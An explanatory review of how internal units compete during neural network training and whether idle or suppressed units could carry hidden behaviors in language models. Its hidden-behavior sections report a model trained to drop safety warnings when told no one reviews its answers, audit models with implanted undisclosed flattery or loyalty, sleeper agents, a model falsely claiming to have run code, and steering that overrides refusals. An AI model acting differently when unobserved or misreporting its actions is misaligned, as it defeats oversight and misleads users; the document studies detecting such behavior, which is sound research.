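# Competition among internal units during neural network training, and what it implies for hidden behaviors

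## Units, circuits and hidden behaviors: the terms and the question

Competition among internal units occurs while a neural network trains. The network's many parts adjust at the same time to reduce one shared error, so whatever one part learns to do leaves less error for the others to correct. The parts end up with very unequal roles. Some work on nearly every input, some only on unusual ones, and some have no measurable effect. "Competition" is a figure of speech, because the parts have no aims and compete only in the sense that they share an error signal.

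This topic matters for AI safety because developers judge a model largely by testing its behavior. If a trained model contains parts that ordinary tests never exercise, those parts might support behavior that the tests never reveal. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the word "unused" makes it harder to answer because it covers several different conditions.

### How a neuron learns, and how it stops learning

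A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function φ. For inputs x, weights w and bias b, the sum is z = w·x + b and the output is a = φ(z). A common choice for φ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent. The training program measures how wrong the network's outputs are with a single number, the loss L. It then computes the gradient, meaning how much the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For a single neuron the chain rule of calculus gives

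∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂a) · φ′(z) · x

where φ′(z) is the slope of the nonlinear function at z. The slope of ReLU is one for positive sums and zero for negative sums. A neuron with a negative sum therefore outputs zero and also gets a zero gradient, and if its sum is negative on every training input, no example ever moves its weights. *Synaptic Stripping* (2023) gives the plainest case, in which all inputs are positive and all weights negative. With weights of −1 and −2, no bias, and inputs of 1 and 3, the sum is −7, and no other pair of positive inputs can lift it above zero. High learning rates and large negative biases make this outcome more likely, according to *Deep Learning Activation Functions* (2024).

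A silent neuron can recover even though its own weights have stopped changing, because earlier layers keep learning through other neurons and may shift its inputs until the sum turns positive. How often this happens seems to depend on the network. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) describes ReLU neurons as often inactive at some point in training but rarely throughout, while *Synaptic Stripping* describes neurons that die early and stay dead.

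Weight decay adds a second force. At each step it shrinks every weight by a small fraction, so that the full update is

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w − ηλw

where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. A weight with no gradient simply fades: if ηλ is 0.0001, about 37 percent of it remains after 10,000 steps. Decay thus wears away whatever an idle neuron had learned earlier. It does not by itself revive a dead ReLU neuron, since shrinking the weights and the bias in the same proportion leaves the sign of the sum as it was.

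### The parts of a language model

Current language models are transformers, an architecture that *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes for general readers. The model splits text into tokens, which are short strings such as "un", "h" and "appiness", and turns each into a vector. A stack of layers, each with attention heads and a feed-forward network, then processes the vectors. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Post-training follows and includes training the model to follow instructions and using reinforcement learning to reward preferred answers.

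An attention head moves information between tokens. It computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for that token and each earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its token gets, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values. The weights must add up to one, so a head always has to attend to something. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) showed that a head with nothing to contribute puts most of its weight on one token, usually the first in the text, whose value has shrunk almost to zero.

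The feed-forward network holds the neurons. In the design that *Prox* (2026) calls the most widely adopted, which Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral all use, each neuron computes two weighted sums of the input instead of one. One sum passes through a gate function called SiLU, and the neuron multiplies the result by the other sum. For the whole layer,

FFN(x) = (xW_up ⊙ SiLU(xW_gate)) W_down

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. As *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) writes it, the gate is SiLU(g) = g·σ(g), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. At g = −5 the gate gives about −0.03, and at −10 about −0.0005. These numbers are tiny but not zero, so a gated neuron seldom dies in the strict ReLU sense. Anyone who counts dead neurons in a modern language model has to choose a threshold, and the count depends on the choice.

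"Unit" here means any part of a network that can win or lose a role in training. Units include neurons, attention heads, and the experts of a mixture-of-experts model, which are parallel subnetworks that each process only some of the tokens. They also include the entries of sparse autoencoders, which are learned dictionaries that researchers use to decompose a network's activations.

### Features, circuits and superposition

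Units are the parts of a network that an engineer can point to, but they may not correspond to what the network represents. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed that a network represents properties of the input, called features, as directions in its activations. Weights connect these features into circuits, which are subgraphs that each carry out one computation. The paper traced how InceptionV1, an image classifier, assembles a dog head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue. One feature excites the next through a positive weight and inhibits it through a negative one, so one circuit can suppress another.

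The same classifier contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues attribute such mixed neurons to superposition, the storage of more features than the layer has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced superposition by training a small network to store five features in two dimensions. When all five features were present most of the time, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, the network stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

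The price is interference. If W_i is the direction of feature i and x_i its strength, then reading feature i off the shared space gives

x_i + Σ_{j≠i} x_j (W_i·W_j)

and the second term is noise from the other features. In a pentagon the overlap between neighboring directions is about 0.31, and between the rest about −0.81, which a ReLU can filter out. A single active feature is enough to disturb the readings of the others, though a negative bias ahead of the ReLU can cancel a small positive error as well. Errors are harder to remove when several features are active together, because they add up and mix with real signals. For independent features that are each present a tenth of the time, any given pair coincides on one input in a hundred. This is why, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, rare features are cheaper to pack into superposition.

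Language models seem to rely heavily on superposition. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) note that these models represent more than fifty thousand tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions, and they found strong superposition in four families of open models. Weight decay controlled the degree of superposition in their toy model, which represented only the most frequent features under strong decay and nearly all features under weak decay. A rare behavior may therefore not need an idle neuron, since it can share neurons already used for other things. Counting idle units does not measure this shared capacity.

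### Four conditions behind the word "unused"

A dead unit activates negligibly or not at all on any input tested, and it gets almost no learning signal. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) defines a dead ReLU neuron as one that outputs zero on the entire training set and continues to do so. For gated layers, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Aurora*, require both a persistently weak gradient and persistently small updates. They consider small updates alone insufficient because a part of the network may change little for a while and still contribute to the output.

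A neuron is dead only relative to a set of inputs. *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) describes the inputs that silence a ReLU neuron as a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The neuron is dead if all the inputs under consideration lie there. An input from the other side would activate it, provided the earlier layers can produce one. But a neuron that was silent throughout training has had no gradient to shape its response on that side, so anything it did there would be an accident of its starting weights. Dewulf and colleagues also found that almost all the dead neurons in one open model were dead on prose, mathematics and code alike, which makes it unlikely that they were specialized for particular subjects. A dead neuron can hold a behavior only after someone, or further training, changes its weights or the weights that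 feed it.

A dormant unit is one whose removal barely changes the outputs on ordinary inputs, though it may matter on others. To remove a unit, researchers commonly set its activation to zero and leave the rest of the network unchanged, as in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026). Guo and colleagues did this to head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B, an open model from Meta. Without the head, the model predicted Wikipedia text about as well as before, but it predicted computer code from GitHub clearly worse. The head mattered on code without any retraining, so a dormant unit can hold a behavior that the network can already produce. Whether a unit counts as dormant also depends on the measure used. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) criticizes earlier studies for looking only at attention weights, and adds measures based on value vectors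 and head outputs.

Rarely active units contribute to the model's computation on a small share of inputs. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) shows neurons whose activation is positive on text in one language and negative on text in the others. Such a neuron already holds a behavior, and an evaluation conducted only in English could easily miss it. Whether a unit counts as dormant or rarely active depends partly on which inputs the tester knows to try. Someone who had only Wikipedia to test with would call the Llama head dormant, while someone who also had code would call it a specialist. Thresholds can mislead too. An existing method called LAPE leaves out neurons that stay below its activity cutoff in every language, even when their activations on one language are distributed differently from the rest.

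A suppressed circuit is intact, but another circuit outweighs or blocks it. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found directions in a language model's activations that indicate whether the model recognizes a person or thing. The researchers used steering, which means pushing the activations along a chosen direction while the model runs, to make a chat model invent facts about unknown entities when it would otherwise have refused to answer. The model already had the circuitry to produce an answer, but the refusal had suppressed it. A suppressed behavior can therefore appear without any change to the weights if an input or an intervention weakens whatever suppresses it, which makes a suppressed circuit a more immediate concern than a dead neuron.

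### Hidden behaviors and the three claims

A hidden behavior is one that a model can produce but does not show under the evaluations it is given. The behavior's trigger is the input condition under which it appears. For example, in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of the open model Qwen3-8B to stop warning users about obvious dangers whenever its instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers. The model still gave the warnings in all other cases. The notice about missing review is the trigger, so a tester who leaves it out will not see the behavior.

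Hidden behaviors can arise without a plot or deliberate design. Kane and colleagues also studied two that nobody is known to have planted. Gemma3-27b-it, an open model from Google, expresses apparent distress, but only after several turns of conversation. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes reports having run code that it has no means of running. The researchers saw none of these false reports with their ordinary test prompts and needed a large automated search to find prompts that produced them.

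Discussions of this subject often conflate three claims that each need their own evidence. The weakest is that trained networks have spare capacity, meaning units that do little or nothing on ordinary inputs. A stronger claim is that someone could deliberately store a hidden behavior in this capacity. The strongest is that ordinary training produces hidden behaviors there without anyone intending it.

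Evidence that a model has a hidden behavior does not show which units carry it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 models, each with one of 14 implanted behaviors that it does not disclose when asked. Some of these, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation, while others, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, may surface only in particular contexts. The suite is strong evidence that a trained model can contain a hidden behavior. But the behaviors were trained in through low-rank adapters, which are compact sets of added weights that alter the network's existing computations, so the results do not establish that idle units carry them. Similarly, the Gemma and Qwen cases are good evidence that ordinary training can leave behaviors that tests miss, but they do not settle whether those behaviors are carried by units that lost out in training or by busy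 ones.

Different kinds of evidence reach different heights on this ladder. Theory can show that a training rule must starve some units under stated assumptions, though not that a large model meets them. Experiments on small networks can follow rival circuits from the first training step, but larger networks may behave differently. Pruning, the removal of weights or units, measures how much a network can lose before its scores fall, and only on the inputs used for scoring. Surveys of trained language models and studies of sparse dictionaries can establish that idle capacity exists, without showing what it would do if activated. Experiments with planted behaviors, including "sleeper agents" that misbehave on a trigger, can prove that hiding is possible but not that it is common. Only studies of ordinary post-training give direct evidence of what training does without being designed to, and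 they have to locate a behavior inside the network as well as observe it. Locating it is difficult because networks do not divide neatly into neurons and heads, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat any account of what a component does as a hypothesis that still needs testing. A behavior found by a detection test is certainly there, but a test that finds nothing may have missed one.

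## Theory: how a small early advantage decides which units learn

### Winner-take-all learning, with and without a rule

Some learning algorithms make units compete by design. In the competitive learning that Rumelhart and Zipser described in 1985, every neuron in a layer responds to an input, but only the most active one updates its weights. A common version of the update moves the winner's weights a fraction η of the way toward the input, w ← w + η(x − w). Suppose one neuron has weights (0, 1), another has (1, 0), and the input is (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron responds with 0.8 and the second with 0.6, so the first wins. With η = 0.1, its weights become (0.06, 0.98), and its response to the same input rises to 0.82. Each win makes the neuron more likely to win again, while neurons that never win keep their initial weights.

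The rule is still in use. Jiménez Nimmo and Mondragón (2025), in *Advancing the Biological Plausibility and Efficacy of Hebbian Convolutional Neural Networks*, used it to train the feature layers of an image classifier. The classifier reached 75.2 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, matching the same network trained by ordinary gradients. Mixture-of-experts models do something similar, since only the experts that the router chooses for a token learn from it.

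Plain gradient descent has no such rule, and every unit with a nonzero gradient updates at every step. Competition arises anyway. Suppose the network's output f is the sum of what its units contribute, f = f₁ + f₂ + …, and the loss is half the squared error, ½(y − f)². Unit i then changes its parameters θ_i by

η (y − f) · ∂f_i/∂θ_i

The factor y − f, called the residual, is the part of the target that the network does not yet produce. Units compete because they share this error, but they don't have to end up with a single winner. Two units could reduce it equally, and whether one wins instead depends on whether an early lead compounds.

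### Two paths and one target

Deep linear networks are the simplest setting for calculating the effect of a small early advantage. They have several layers but no nonlinearity, so a single layer could compute the same function. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) showed that their learning is still nonlinear and changes with depth.

Take two parallel paths of L linear layers each, whose strengths w₁ and w₂ must add up to a target of 1. Assume that each path is balanced, meaning that all its layers have the same weight a, so that w = a^L. The gradient for one layer is the product of the other L − 1 weights times the remaining error. A small change in that layer alters w by the same product again. Summing over all L layers gives

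dw/dt = L · a^(2L−2) · (1 − w₁ − w₂) = L · w^(2−2/L) · (1 − w₁ − w₂)

Now start one path at 0.001 and the other at 0.002 and train until the error is gone.

| Layers per path | Weaker path ends at | Stronger path ends at | Final ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4995 | 0.5005 | 1.002 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 2 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.966 | 28 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.9905 | 104 to 1 |
| Very many | 0.002 | 0.998 | 500 to 1 |

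We can explain the pattern by dividing the growth equation by w, which gives a path's percentage growth rate as L · w^(1−2/L) times the remaining error. With two layers the exponent is zero, so both paths grow by the same percentage and their ratio stays constant. With three layers the rate is proportional to the cube root of w. The stronger path's percentage growth rate starts out 26 percent higher than the weaker path's, and as its lead widens, so does the gap between their relative rates. This happens because each layer in a deep path receives its error signal through all the other layers, so weak layers reduce the signal several times over.

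Dividing one path's equation by the other's removes both time and the remaining error. For L above 2, the difference between w₁^(2/L−1) and w₂^(2/L−1) therefore stays constant throughout training. With three layers, the difference is 10 − 7.94 = 2.06. Only one pair of strengths that adds up to 1 has that difference, so those are the final values.

Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2022), in *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways*, derived this relation as an approximation for wide networks with random starting weights. They followed 100 random starts at depths of 2, 3, 8 and 13 layers, and the deeper the paths, the more runs ended with one path carrying nearly the whole feature. In an infinitely wide network, the two paths would start out identical and share the feature evenly. At finite width, a random difference between the paths remains and determines which one wins,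 so two training runs on the same data can have different winners. Their simulations of nonlinear networks showed the same tendency.

The starting size matters as much as the depth. If the three-layer paths start at 0.1 and 0.2, the final ratio is only 2.75 to 1. If they start at 0.000001 and 0.000002, it is about 10,000 to 1, because the lead compounds for much longer before the error is gone.

The even-handed result for two layers also depends on the layers being balanced. For a path with layer weights a and b, the strength ab grows at the rate a² + b² times the remaining error. A path with weights 1 and 0 contributes nothing at first but grows fast, because the large weight gives the small one a large gradient. If it trains alongside a balanced path whose strength starts at 0.001, it ends up supplying about 0.996 of the target, even though its strength was lower at the start. *A Theory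 of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025) studies this case with two pathways of one hidden neuron each. It defines specialization as one pathway reaching its final value before the other has begun to learn, which imbalanced starting weights can cause.

### When an advantage counts, and when it fades

If growth compounds, a disturbance should matter early in training and hardly at all later. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) tested this in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* by temporarily freezing one of two paths. In simulations of 1,000 epochs, freezing one path for the first 15 shifted features to the other, and the shift grew with depth. A freeze of the same length starting at epoch 100 had a negligible effect. When they trained a four-layer network with 100 units per layer, freezing one path for the first 150 epochs left the other with every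 feature. Freezing a path in the middle of training affected only the features the network had not yet learned.

In another experiment, Kleinman and colleagues froze path B for the first 200 epochs and permanently disabled one feature in path A. Path B later learned that feature and nothing else. The delay had not damaged path B, but the only error left to correct came from the feature missing in path A. A losing path like this is a potential substitute that acquires a function only if some error remains or reappears.

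The two-path calculation assumes infinitely small training steps, and larger steps can reverse the result. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, consider sharpness, which measures how strongly the loss curves around a solution. Gradient descent with step size η cannot settle where the sharpness exceeds 2/η, because each step overshoots by more than the last. For a feature of size σ carried by balanced paths with strengths σ_h, the sharpness is

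L · Σ_h σ_h^(2−2/L)

In the three-layer example, this is 3 when one path carries everything and about 2.4 when the two paths share equally. A step size slightly above 0.67 therefore makes the single-path solution unstable but leaves the shared one stable. One path first becomes dominant, as in winner-take-all training. Training then begins to oscillate, and the oscillations transfer strength from the dominant path to the other. Kim and Lee saw the same two phases in a small nonlinear network with two paths.

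This is the most serious objection to applying winner-take-all results to practice, since practical training often uses steps large enough to reach this regime. But the reversal applies only to features whose own sharpness exceeds the limit. A feature a tenth as large as the one in the example has a single-path sharpness of about 0.14, so the step size would have to exceed 14 to rebalance it. Consistent with this, Kim and Lee find that a given step size rebalances only the strongest few features. Rare features add little to the average loss and so contribute little sharpness, which suggests that they are the most likely to stay concentrated in whichever path won them.

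### The neural race and its bias toward shared pathways

The paths so far differed only in their starting weights. In real networks, pathways also differ in how many tasks they serve, and *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) analyzes how this affects the competition. It studies gated deep linear networks, in which every layer is linear but gates switch neurons or connections on and off for each input. A ReLU neuron can be viewed as a linear neuron whose gate opens when its summed input is positive. The gates allow a network to learn nonlinear tasks. A gated network with four pathways learned the exclusive-or problem, which no linear network can solve, along nearly the same loss curve as an ordinary ReLU network. However, Saxe and colleagues chose the gates in advance, whereas a ReLU network has to develop its own.

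Once the gates are fixed, the error signal for a pathway p is

Σ^yx(p) − Σ_j W_j Σ^x(j, p)

The first term measures how well the pathway's inputs predict the target. The second subtracts what each pathway j that ends at the same output already explains, weighted by how the inputs of j and p correlate while both are switched on. Pathways that are never on together do not compete, so a circuit that operates only on unusual inputs competes only with whatever else is active on those inputs. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) extends this framework to ReLU networks that learn features and separates the same influences.

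Each layer adds up the error signals of all the pathways that run through it, so a layer that serves more tasks learns faster. Saxe and colleagues illustrated this with a network that has to learn routes from M input domains to M output domains. It could give every route its own hidden layer or send all of them through a shared one. In their reduced equations, the learning speed of a hidden layer is proportional to the number P of routes that pass through it, and the speed of the input and output layers is proportional to √P. With ten input and ten output domains, there are 100 routes, so the shared hidden layer learns 100 times faster than a dedicated one when their weights are equal, and the input and output layers learn ten times faster. If both solutions start in the same network, the shared one removes the error before the dedicated ones have grown.

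The strength of this bias depends on how many routes are trained. When the researchers trained only a few routes per input domain, sharing sped up learning only slightly and the network failed on the remaining routes. When they trained about 40 percent of the routes, the network reliably learned the shared solution and also handled the untrained routes. The same threshold appeared with real images. The tasks there were combinations of rotated inputs and rearranged outputs, with 1,600 combinations for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for handwritten digits. Transfer also required small starting weights. Networks with large starting weights also reached zero training error, but they didn't form a shared representation and failed on the untrained routes.

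A behavior that can reuse existing machinery should be learned faster than one that needs its own units, so busy units are a more natural place to look for a rare behavior than idle ones. The network also acquired abilities on routes it had never been trained on. These abilities used no idle capacity, but a tester who checked only the trained routes would have missed them. The experiments used tasks built to fit together, so they do not show how often language models acquire such abilities.

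### Alternating Gradient Flows, one contest at a time

The race reduction describes pathways built into the network's architecture. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) instead describes how individual neurons in a two-layer network acquire their roles. Its theory applies when all weights start close to zero. The loss then typically falls in sudden drops separated by long plateaus, and the network learns a new feature at each drop.

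In this analysis, neurons are active if their weights are large enough to affect the output and dormant if their weights are still near zero. "Dormant" has a narrower meaning here than in the previous section. At the start of training every neuron is dormant, so the residual is the whole target.

During a plateau the dormant neurons evolve independently, because none contributes enough to alter the residual that they all see. Each has a utility

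U_i = E_x[ f_i(x) · r(x) ]

which is the average, over the inputs x, of the neuron's output times the residual r. A neuron that fires where output is missing has high utility. Gradient descent changes the neuron's weights in two ways at once. It quickly rotates them toward the direction of highest utility, and it slowly increases their size, at a rate

d‖θ_i‖/dt = η κ ‖θ_i‖^(κ−1) U_i

where U_i is now the utility at unit size. The exponent κ counts how many weights multiply together in the neuron's output. It is 2 for a neuron with one layer of input weights, one of output weights and a roughly linear response near zero.

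The first neuron to reach a size of about 1 activates and ends the plateau. With κ = 2, size grows exponentially, so modest differences in utility have large effects. If two neurons start at size 0.001 and one has twice the utility of the other, the lower-utility neuron has reached only 0.03 when the higher-utility one reaches 1. A neuron's contribution scales with the square of its size, so the lower-utility neuron then supplies about a thousandth of its full output.

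The active neurons then adjust together until they fit as much of the target as they can, and the loss drops. An active neuron can become dormant again in this phase if the adjustment drives its weights back toward zero. The part of the target that the active neurons don't fit becomes the new residual. This redefines the utility of every neuron that is still dormant, so a direction that was useful before may now have no value. The dormant neurons start from the size and direction they had reached, turn toward the remaining error, and compete again. The process stops when no dormant neurons are left or when the loss has reached a local minimum. In the second case, some neurons may never activate, only because the active neurons left no error for them to reduce.

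Kunin and colleagues applied the same description to attention heads in a simplified transformer with attention but no nonlinearity, trained to infer a linear relationship from examples in its input. A head's query, key and value weights multiply together, so κ is 3 and an early lead matters much more. If two heads have the same utility but start at sizes 0.001 and 0.002, the larger one activates in half the time the smaller one would need, and by then the smaller has only grown to 0.002. Each winning head learns the strongest pattern in the inputs that no other head has learned. The predicted sequence of loss drops closely matched the simulated training.

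The theory also predicts the order in which networks acquire features in modular addition. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, extended the theory to longer sequences of operations and found that the number of neurons a task requires depends heavily on the architecture. A two-layer network must grow exponentially wider as the sequence lengthens, while a recurrent network can process the elements one at a time and a deeper network can combine adjacent pairs in parallel. The same number of neurons may therefore be far more than one architecture needs and too few for another.

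For diagonal linear networks, in which each neuron handles a single input coordinate, Kunin and colleagues proved that this description converges to gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For ordinary two-layer linear networks, they conjecture the same result and support it with simulations, but there is still no general proof.

### Gradient starvation

Competition is stronger with cross-entropy, the loss function that classifiers and language models use. It penalizes the network for giving the correct answer a low probability. In a two-way choice where the network favors the right answer by a margin m, the error signal has size 1/(1 + e^m). This is 0.5 when the network is undecided, about 0.007 at a margin of 5 and about 0.00005 at a margin of 10. Once any one feature is enough to classify an example correctly and confidently, training on that example does almost nothing to strengthen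 the other features it contains.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. It analyzes a class in which every example contains one feature and only a fraction also contain a second, equally informative one. The frequent feature slows the learning of the rare one. In one experiment, the researchers brightened all the dog pictures and darkened all the cat pictures in a training set. The network classified both the training images and a similarly altered test set perfectly, but it failed on unaltered photographs. Ears and whiskers were still visible in the training images, but once the network could classify the images by brightness, there was no error left to make it learn those features.

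*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives the effect a precise form. Let s₁ and s₂ be the strengths of two features in the training data and z₂* the network's response to the second at the end of training. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0

or in words, if making the first feature stronger leaves the second less well learned. The theorem shows that this happens whenever the first feature is the stronger and the two are slightly coupled, meaning that they occur in the same examples. It covers a two-way classification with two features, in a network so wide that training barely changes its internal representations.

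In one small example, researchers trained a network of 500 hidden neurons to separate two groups of points in a plane. When the groups overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network used both coordinates and drew a curved boundary. Shifting the points just enough to open a gap of 0.1 made the network use the horizontal coordinate alone. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimizer did not change this, but a penalty on large outputs did, because it kept the margins from growing so large that the error signal vanished.

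Starvation affects features more than units. The theorem covers very wide networks, where neurons compete least in the way Kunin and colleagues describe, so the two theories apply to different regimes, though competition occurs in both. The network never learns a starved feature, so that feature is not hidden inside it. The hidden behavior in the brightness experiment came from the winner, a classifier that looked perfect on every test that shared the shortcut. The researchers put that shortcut into the data deliberately. Accidental shortcuts work by the same mechanism, but the experiment does not show how common they are.

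### What happens to the losers

The losers include units that never grew and circuits that were once useful but stopped being so when a rival took over or the data changed. Units that never grew can contain little hidden behavior, because their weights are close to their random starting values. Circuits that were once useful contain something learned, and weight decay determines how long it lasts.

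With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, the fraction of an unused weight left after 100,000 steps is

(1 − 0.0003 × 0.1)^100,000 ≈ e^(−3) ≈ 0.05

or about 5 percent, with a half-life of roughly 23,000 steps. A circuit that runs through several layers fades faster than its weights do, because its effect depends on their product. Two layers at 5 percent leave 0.25 percent of the original strength, and three leave about 0.01 percent.

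These figures assume a constant learning rate. For any schedule, the surviving fraction is e^(−λS), where S is the sum of the learning rates over every step, so lowering the rate linearly to zero over the same 100,000 steps leaves about 22 percent. Fine-tuning for 5,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 and the same decay coefficient leaves 99.5 percent of an unused weight. Decay can therefore erase an abandoned circuit over a long pretraining run, but it cannot be expected to do so during brief fine-tuning.

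Most circuits are neither always used nor never used. Suppose a circuit operates on a fraction p of the training examples, and on each of those the gradient pushes one of its weights away from zero with average strength g. Decay pulls the weight back with strength λw on every example. The average change per step is

Δw = η (p·g − λ·w)

so the weight holds or grows only if p·g is at least λ·w. Frequency of use times gradient per use must match the decay. The learning rate affects how fast the weight changes but not whether it survives. For a weight of 0.02 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, a circuit used on one example in 100 needs a gradient of 0.2 per use, and one used on one example in 10,000 needs a gradient of 20.

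The gradient is not a fixed quantity, because it shrinks as the circuit gets better at its job. If a single weight has to reach 1 and its gradient is the remaining gap 1 − w, it settles where p(1 − w) = λw, which gives

w = p / (p + λ)

With λ = 0.1, a one-layer circuit reaches 0.91 of its target if it is used on every example, 0.5 if used on a tenth of examples, and 0.09 if used on a hundredth. It grows weaker with rarity but never quite disappears. A balanced two-layer circuit survives only if p is above λ, in which case it settles at 1 − λ/p. Below that threshold it decays to nothing, because as its weights shrink, each layer passes a weaker signal to the other, so the gradient shrinks along with the decay and cannot stop it. A three-layer circuit needs p to exceed about 2.1 times λ to survive, and even then it decays to nothing if it starts too small.

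These toy numbers are not thresholds for language models, which retain facts that appeared very rarely in their training data. A surprising token can produce a strong gradient. Language models also usually train with Adam or a related optimizer, which divides each weight's gradient by an estimate of that gradient's recent size. A weight used only by a rare circuit has small average gradients, and the division scales them up. A weight shared with frequently active circuits doesn't get this boost, because their gradients dominate the estimate, but those circuits may keep the weight from decaying anyway. The form of the condition still applies to language models. A circuit that operates only on a trigger absent from the training data has p = 0, so its own use doesn't protect it, and it persists only if training ends soon enough or if its weights also serve another function.

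### A proposed account based on spectral gaps

Weight decay is not the only threat to an established circuit, since learning something new can also overwrite it. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, proposes a measure of that risk. It is based on the neural tangent kernel, a table of how strongly a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. The kernel's eigenvalues rank the patterns that the network can learn, from fastest to slowest. Let g be the gap between the slowest pattern in the leading group and the next one down, and let K̇ be the rate at which the kernel itself is changing. The proposed quantity is

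A = ‖K̇‖ / (η g²)

Circuits should survive when A is far below 1, reorganize when it is near 1, and be lost when it is far above 1. A wide gap would keep an established circuit from mixing with its neighbors. Xu also expects the gap to widen as networks gain parameters relative to their data, which would make circuits in larger networks more durable.

The experimental support concerns a related gap, measured in the most recent weight updates of models with 150,000 to 124 million parameters. Changes in that gap came before grokking in all 24 runs with weight decay and in one of 24 without it. Grokking is the sudden onset of generalization long after a network has fitted its training data. These results link the gap to the formation of new abilities, but the claim about survival is still a proposal, based on an argument that Xu labels heuristic.

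### What the assumptions leave open for large models

Almost every exact result here depends on small starting weights, infinitely small training steps, and networks that are linear, have only two layers or have gates chosen beforehand. Language models meet none of these conditions. They have dozens of nonlinear layers, they learn from noisy batches with adaptive optimizers, and their skip connections create paths of many different lengths. Path length alone can decide which path learns. In the equation for the two-path example, a two-layer path of strength 0.001 grows almost seven times as fast as a three-layer path of the same strength. Kim and Lee found that large steps can undo this kind of advantage too, but they tested this on linear paths of three to seven layers and leave attention heads and mixtures of experts to future work.

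Reports of neuron death under Muon, a recent alternative to Adam, suggest that the choice of optimizer may matter too. The outcome also depends on the starting scale. At one extreme, a small early advantage decides which units learn, and some neurons never activate. At the other, the random starting features are rich enough that the network fits its data without changing any unit much. The theory does not establish where a given language model lies between these extremes, or whether all its layers lie in the same place.

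## Small-network experiments: rival circuits observed during training

Before training a small network, researchers can sometimes list the circuits that could solve its task. They can then measure each circuit at every training step and inspect what remains of the losing ones. A losing circuit might disappear, lose some of its parts to the winner, or keep working unnoticed. A circuit that keeps working would already be a hidden behavior, and leftover parts could make a lost behavior easier to restore.

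### Modular addition: 29 circles and a few survivors

Modular addition wraps around, like hours on a clock. With a modulus p of 59, the sum of 40 and 30 is 11, because 70 is 59 plus 11. A network can solve such problems by placing the numbers around a circle and adding their angles. The number 40 is at about 244 degrees and 30 is at about 183. These add up to about 427 degrees, which is a full turn plus 67 degrees, the position of 11.

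More than one circle will do. The circle of frequency k puts the number t at the point

(cos(2πkt/p), sin(2πkt/p))

so that each step from one number to the next covers k places on the circle. A modulus of 59 allows 29 different circles. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, followed all of them through training.

Their network gives each number an embedding, which is a list of 128 adjustable values, and passes the embeddings of both inputs through two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The embeddings start out random, and a random embedding contains a little of every circle. The Fourier transform measures how much. If E_n is the embedding of the number n, the signal of circle k is

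‖F_k‖², where F_k = Σ_n e^(−2πikn/p) E_n

After 30,000 training steps, only three to five circles had a substantial signal. The others had shrunk almost to zero, and the numbers once spread around them had collapsed into the center.

To find out what determines whether a circle survives, the researchers took ten random starting embeddings and trained each one 50 times, varying the other starting weights and the data. How often a circle survived had a correlation of 0.85 with its initial signal. They also rescaled single circles in the starting embedding. A circle far above the average survived almost every time, and one far below it rarely did. How quickly the signal changed in the first few steps also predicted survival.

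A linear classifier that used both predictors separated survivors from losers with 83.8 percent accuracy. That figure means little without the share of survivors in the sample. If four of 29 circles survive, guessing that every circle dies is right 86 percent of the time. The rescaling experiment is better evidence because it tested the effect of changing the early advantage.

The strength of each circle's starting signal doesn't fully determine which circles survive, though. In one test, Ding and colleagues gave two circles a strong starting signal and set all the others close to zero. The strongest circle always survived, but sometimes a near-zero circle recovered and the second-strongest died out. In another test, they left only the strongest circle in the starting embedding, and the network grew new ones and finished with four. This probably happens because the later layers start with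 large random weights that respond to every frequency, so they send a gradient back to a circle even when its own signal is zero.

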